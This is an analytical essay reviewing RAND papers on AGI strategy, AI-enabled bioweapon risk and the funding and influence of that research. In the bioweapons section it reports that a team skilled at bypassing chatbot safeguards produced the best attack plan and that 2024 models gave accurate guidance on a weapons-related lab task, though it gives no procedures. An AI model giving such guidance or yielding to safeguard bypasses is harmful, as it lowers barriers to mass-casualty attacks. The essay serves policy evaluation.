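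In Jackson's own version, the runner-up's losses are only 5 percent lower than the winner's. The runner-up still catches up because he makes the losses almost as large as the benefits. Suppose both countries gain 100 a year and the leader loses 90. A rival that starts two years later with 5 percent lower losses catches up in the seventh year. If the leader loses only 10, catching up takes 362 years. Resilience is therefore a strong competitive advantage if AI accidents cancel most of the gains, but a very weak one if they stay minor. Jackson agrees that resilience matters more as the risks grow, and he presents it as a hedge because the future is uncertain.

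His arithmetic also holds costs constant and sets aside the possibility that worries Hendrycks and colleagues most, which is that the first country to reach advanced AI gets a massive and durable advantage. If that country can disarm its rivals in year one, the totals in year 14 won't matter.

His practical suggestions don't depend on the arithmetic. Firms could limit how fast an agent can act, so it can't place thousands of orders by mistake. Infrastructure operators could keep manual controls, and data centres could develop ways to shut off one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off other customers. Emergency managers could rehearse AI incidents. Most of these measures work even if nobody knows who or what caused the trouble, which is an advantage over threats of retaliation.

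Firms face a weakest-link problem. A firm's precautions protect it less if its suppliers take none, so each firm has a reason to wait for the others to act. Jackson draws this idea from research on infrastructure protection after the September 11 attacks, and suggests that businesses work together or that governments take the lead.

### What rivals could do together

Michael Chase and William Marcellino's Perspective (PE-A4189-1) examines US and Chinese incentives across Mitre and Predd's five problems and considers what the two countries have reason to do together. According to *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), a RAND newsletter item about the paper, they think "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably leave both countries better placed to avoid bad outcomes. They don't expect cooperation to happen by itself, and they call for careful diplomacy to begin at once, partly to keep competition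 from turning into a war that neither side wants.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon suggests that both governments share an interest in keeping AI-designed weapons away from individuals, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects monitoring to be much harder in biology, where wide access to the science also brings enormous benefits. He is more pessimistic about agreements between them on propaganda and subversion.

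Shared interests may not be enough to change behaviour. RAND's modelling suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge is hard to achieve because each side must know the risks, know that the other side knows them, and so on. Talks are one way to build it. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and the US and Chinese governments have announced that they will resume their official dialogue. The unofficial talks have produced useful reports, including on terminology, but are still far from producing agreed limits.

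### The AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think ordinary arms control can't work for AI. Arms control needs inspections that reveal cheating without revealing too much else. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant and learn little about a country's conventional forces. But military and civilian AI look alike, and both are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. To tell a permitted system from a forbidden one, inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for use, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control.

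They propose making AI-enabled weapons recognisable instead of trying to limit AI itself. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with missiles, for other reasons. In the 1960s, they deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos and kept the rockets above ground, which let observers tell them apart.

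A cartel of leading states and companies would set the rules. Members might have to put verifiable watermarks in military AI, run it on distinct hardware and make its decisions explainable. They would supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group demands safeguards from buyers of civilian nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons, such as access to government customers. They point to the American chemical industry, which accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets might have cost it $600 million a year.

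The watermark identifies military systems, but a missing mark doesn't prove that a system is civilian. A cheat would leave the mark off or adapt a commercial system, which Vaynman and Volpe say could take only hours. They propose audits, but auditors who search civilian systems for hidden military uses would run into the same secrecy problem that defeats arms control. Their best reply is that early rules make later cheating harder. Iran, for example, found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted safeguards.

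In a footnote, they also say the cartel would fail if a secret lead could last long or bring a large advantage, because states would be too tempted to cheat. That is particularly true if the first state to reach AGI could eliminate its adversaries, so the plan depends on the most frightening claims about AGI being wrong.

### Common ground

Predd and colleagues try to find common ground in these disputes. They argue that humanity needs two things to enjoy the benefits of AI. One is an ecosystem in which people and AI coexist and people keep meaningful control over their own lives. The other is a global security architecture stable enough for people to build that ecosystem while states compete. Each depends on the other, so a government would fail if it lost control of its AI while rushing to beat its rivals, or if its careful safety plan collapsed in a war.

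Predd and colleagues also write that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding "futures where their capacity ...". That is probably true, but this shared interest leads to cooperation only if both governments are worried enough about losing self-determination to an AI system. A government that is more afraid of losing it to a rival with AGI has a reason to race.

The framework is more useful for finding gaps in a strategy than for choosing one. Jackson's measures, for instance, would help a society live with unreliable AI but do little to stop a great-power war. The AI cartel would make weapons easier to recognise but would not ensure that people stay in charge of the economy.

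### What the choice depends on

Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how suddenly AGI will arrive. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that AI could soon automate its own development and leave rivals helpless, a state that relies on resilience may be preparing for the wrong danger. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and expects wide adoption to take countries more than a few years. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. But even if progress is gradual, Mazarr's thousand steps could all happen within a year or two. His strategy would then work only if the country that was behind could respond to each step before the next few arrived.

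The strategies also require different amounts of information about rivals. A state that threatens sabotage has to know when a project is becoming dangerous, and members of a cartel have to know whether the others are cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector would help with both. It would examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project obeyed the rules, so no human inspector would learn any secrets. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would still have to trust the inspector's software. Resilience has the advantage of requiring less information, because a country can add manual controls to its power grid without knowing anything about a rival's data centres.

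That makes resilience the best place to start, and some of it would be useful even if AGI never came. As Jackson notes, better biosecurity also protects people against natural diseases. It is unclear whether resilience can keep pace with AI, since new models can spread within days while utilities and hospitals take years to replace their equipment. Resilience would also do little against a rival that can disarm everyone else. If that danger is real, governments will need sabotage or an agreement as well. Either would require them to know much more about each other's AI projects than Mazarr thinks their intelligence services can reliably find out.

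## How reliable the papers are: evidence, funding and influence

Nobody can yet observe how governments would behave with AGI, so there is little evidence to check RAND's AGI papers against. One of Mitre and Predd's five problems, whether AI helps untrained people build weapons of mass destruction, is easier to study. RAND has published an experiment on AI and biological attacks as a research report, and more recently Perspectives on the same subject.

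### An experiment with 2023 chatbots

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether chatbots built on the large language models of summer 2023 helped people plan an attack. They formed 12 teams of three researchers and gave each team one of four fictional roles, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Of the three teams given each role, one chosen at random had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

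Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. They scored alone, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores, and scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biology and security scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a high score in one could not make up for a very low score in the other. One plan got 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gives 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

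| Information available | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and chatbot A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and chatbot B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both chatbot groups | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with chatbots did slightly worse. But if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not usefully help plan such an attack.

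The main strength of this design is its comparison group. Argument alone can't establish how well people would have done without AI, and users are poor judges of it. One team said chatbot B had given it the information it needed, but its plan got the lowest score of the 12.

The experiment had only twelve teams, though. The published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The experiment would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit of roughly 1.4 points. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect from those models, but little evidence either way about a modest one.

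Results from three extra teams, all with chatbots, suggest that the people mattered more than the software. Two teams that knew little about biology or chatbots had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15. The highest score, 5.24, went to a team skilled at bypassing chatbots' safeguards, although it had no particular background in biology or operations. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to diligent reading of published research. Its score is slightly inflated, because only four experts marked the plan and they did not discuss it as a group, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

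Every inexperienced team had a chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI helps beginners, the people Mitre and Predd worry about. It also tested only planning, not laboratory work.

RAND's peer review missed an arithmetic error in a paper by Mouton and colleagues, which gives 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001 percent instead of about 0.017 percent. The error doesn't affect the paper's experiment.

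### The argument that models already help

Brent and McKelvey reach a much more worrying conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published as a Perspective (PE-A3853-1) on 31 December 2025. They reject the assumption, common in safety assessments, that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words.

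Their main case study is the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011 with no scientific training, having learned largely from material online. From this case and past efforts to write down laboratory procedures, they list "elements of success" that a language model could explain in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task chosen as a test case. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

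The conversations covered newer models and laboratory work, which the experiment had missed. They are also a reasonable way to refute the claim that models can't give such guidance, because a few accurate answers are enough. But nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory, and no comparison group attempted the task without AI, so the evidence doesn't establish the "increase" in the title.

The Norwegian case and the success of Mouton's top team both support the claim that a determined person can learn difficult technical work from text. But the bomber did it without a language model, so his case doesn't show how much a model would add. He was also chosen as an example because he succeeded, and the many people who tried something similar and gave up left no manifestos to study.

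Revision only partly softened the paper's tone. In the abstract of a June 2025 working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey warned that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to help. By December they had replaced this warning with a milder line about broader interventions, but they had also stated without qualification that models can already guide weapon development.

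*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues the opposite. It says the evidence available at the time did not show that public language models added meaningfully to the risk already posed by the internet, and that information is only one of several things an attacker needs. The disagreement is hard to settle because, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains, much of the evidence about attackers and their technical bottlenecks is confidential, and the weapons are so dangerous that testing is often prohibited.

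### What newer tests can show

*Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026, PE-A4710-1) is better suited to the Perspective format. It advises readers on how to interpret tests of AI agents that carry out multi-step scientific tasks, and it draws on the team's own tests. The team considers such tests promising but easy to misread, because choices about how to define, design, run, score and document a test affect what its results imply about risk. Mouton's experiment is a good example, since a reader who knows only the headline result could easily take it as reassurance about beginners.

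Three of the four contributors then worked on a research report with measurements, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). Lee and colleagues tested seven agents on specialised biology software. The agents could manage initial interactions with it, which might lower the expertise an attacker needs. Lee and colleagues call for separate tests of whether agents can design anything with these tools.

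Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, asked which test questions still reveal anything. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest version, a model with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

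1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)).

If *a* is 4 points above *d*, the model succeeds 98.2 percent of the time and a model one point better succeeds 99.3 percent of the time, so the question barely distinguishes them. When *a* equals *d*, the same improvement raises the success rate from 50 to 73 percent. Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

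These results make the 2024 experiment a poor guide to current models and make Brent and McKelvey's worry more credible. But they measure what AI can do on a computer, not how much further a person gets with AI than without it. That was the central question in Mouton's experiment, and it is still unanswered for current models.

### Reviewed reports that rest on judgement

RAND publishes its AGI exercises as research reports, but they depend on opinion almost as much as the Perspectives do. Smith and colleagues describe the format in their report on the robot insurgency scenario. Ten to 16 people play two turns in two hours with no preparation, discussing what the president should do while notetakers record what they say.

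Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times, with 60 to 96 participants in total if the groups were the usual size. Participants' advice depended heavily on what they already believed. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The scenario assumed both a Chinese crash programme and an American breakthrough, so the games provide no evidence about how likely either is.

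Peer reviewers can check whether a report on a game summarises the discussions fairly, but not whether the players were right. Smith and colleagues, whose two reviewers also worked at RAND, acknowledge the limits of games. They use them to explore problems whose structure is still unclear, and don't judge which policies are best until they have run enough games to look for trends.

The games are better evidence of what officials would find they lacked. In Two Moonshots, for instance, participants wanted a quick way to tell whether a rival's AGI would bring a lasting advantage, a need that an essayist working alone might not have thought of.

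### Who pays

The September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues lists eight sources of gifts to RAND's AGI work: Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Good Ventures, Longview, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Some gave money and others recommended gifts. Jackson's July 2026 paper lists seven. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is missing, and RAND doesn't explain why. Open Philanthropy appears as Coefficient Giving, the name it adopted in November 2025.

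The eight named donors were also not all independent of one another. Open Philanthropy advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, on where to give.

Neither paper gives amounts, but the donors have disclosed some of their earlier gifts to RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records $5.5 million in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records $10.5 million that October. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) records another $2.5 million. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the combined $18.5 million at his discretion. He put some of it into a training programme, RAND's graduate school and a centre for research on China, so the total doesn't show how much the AGI papers cost.

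RAND states that its donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", but this doesn't cover the choice of subject. A donor worried about catastrophic AI risk can get more papers on it by funding researchers who study it, without influencing what they conclude. Open Philanthropy listed its gifts under catastrophic AI risk.

Some evidence suggests that the conclusions are independent of the donors. RAND published Mouton's result three months after the second gift, and it undercut warnings about AI and biological weapons that many people close to these donors took seriously. The donor-funded 2025 collection also includes James Fearon's argument that AGI won't overturn nuclear deterrence. So the donors probably influence RAND's choice of questions much more than the conclusions it publishes. The same donors also funded the research reports on the AGI games, so a reader who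 distrusts the money can't avoid it by reading those reports instead of Perspectives.

### The dispute over independence

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was planning grants for AI safety research. The members complained that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to provide evidence for their claims. That month, Politico cited two unnamed people who said RAND was one of the intended recipients (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). RAND did not answer questions about the reported partnership, and the agency said it had made no decision.

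In a footnote, the lawmakers cited a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. They wrote a month before Mouton and colleagues published their results, so they must have meant an earlier paper. The random assignment and published scores in Mouton's experiment address part of the lawmakers' complaint. But RAND chooses its own reviewers even for research reports, and a committee that wanted academic review would trust a Perspective even less.

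Politico also reported a broader criticism. Matheny and other senior RAND staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with its resources and has heavily funded AI safety. Many AI and biosecurity researchers told the outlet that the movement exaggerates catastrophic risks for which there is little evidence, and some suspected it was distracting regulators from AI's existing harms. This is a fair challenge to RAND's choice of subjects, but it doesn't show whether a given paper is right.

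Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts for President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that RAND exists to do research on critical topics and then share it. RAND also described its part as initial recommendations for some provisions.

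Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the matter in a letter to Matheny in September 2024. He noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress shortly before. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. That description appears to have been out of date, since VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* had reported that Matheny's term would end at the end of 2023. Even so, holding a seat on the trust while RAND was advising on rules for companies like Anthropic was a real conflict of interest.

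The argument has continued since the Biden administration ended. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* again examines donor-funded groups and government staffing, but cautions that Matheny's ties to another think tank with the same backers don't prove that those backers dictated his opinions. Critics have shown that RAND's staff, donors and government contacts overlap, but they haven't identified any RAND research finding that a donor changed.

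### How a Perspective becomes a "RAND report"

Mitre's Senate testimony of March 2025 is the clearest case of an AGI Perspective reaching lawmakers. Its footnotes credit the paper he wrote with Predd and include disclaimers that the opinions are his alone and that the testimony "is not a research publication". In the main text, however, he tells the senators, "Our work has revealed that AGI presents five hard national security problems." The word "revealed" makes the five problems sound like a research finding, when they are a useful way of sorting worries.

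The same sentence appears in a video on RAND's page for the testimony, where Mitre also advises officials to understand the technology, prepare for contingencies and look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". It is hard to tell whether any of this changed policy. RAND's influence on the 2023 executive order is much better documented, but it came through drafts and testimony. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a possibility Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra had warned of in a 2024 Perspective on generative AI.

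Other writers often ignore the distinction between RAND's series. Cruz calls a Perspective about the metaverse a "report" and writes that "RAND proposes" ideas from Helmus and Chandra's paper, as if the organisation had adopted them. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls Brent and McKelvey's Perspective a "RAND Report" and a "whitepaper". The commentary describes their conclusions at length but omits their methods and results, the paper's weakest parts.

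Academic citations can omit the Perspective label. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists Paskov's paper with "RAND" as the only publisher, and only the word "perspectives" in the web address identifies the series. Smith and colleagues' peer-reviewed RAND report cites Mitre and Predd's Perspective to support its opening remarks on AGI and national security. The press tends to refer to the people rather than the series. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes what "the RAND team" has been exploring, a description that covers both experiments and opinion papers.

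The papers also have readers in China. On 30 March 2026, Yuan Luming, a research assistant at Fudan University in Shanghai, introduced a Chinese translation of Predd and colleagues' common-ground paper as "RAND's recent report". The Fudan editors were most struck by its claim that the two countries share an interest in keeping control of their own futures. They also adjusted the text to meet "the publication standards of think tank research", so Chinese readers saw an opinion paper presented in the style of research.
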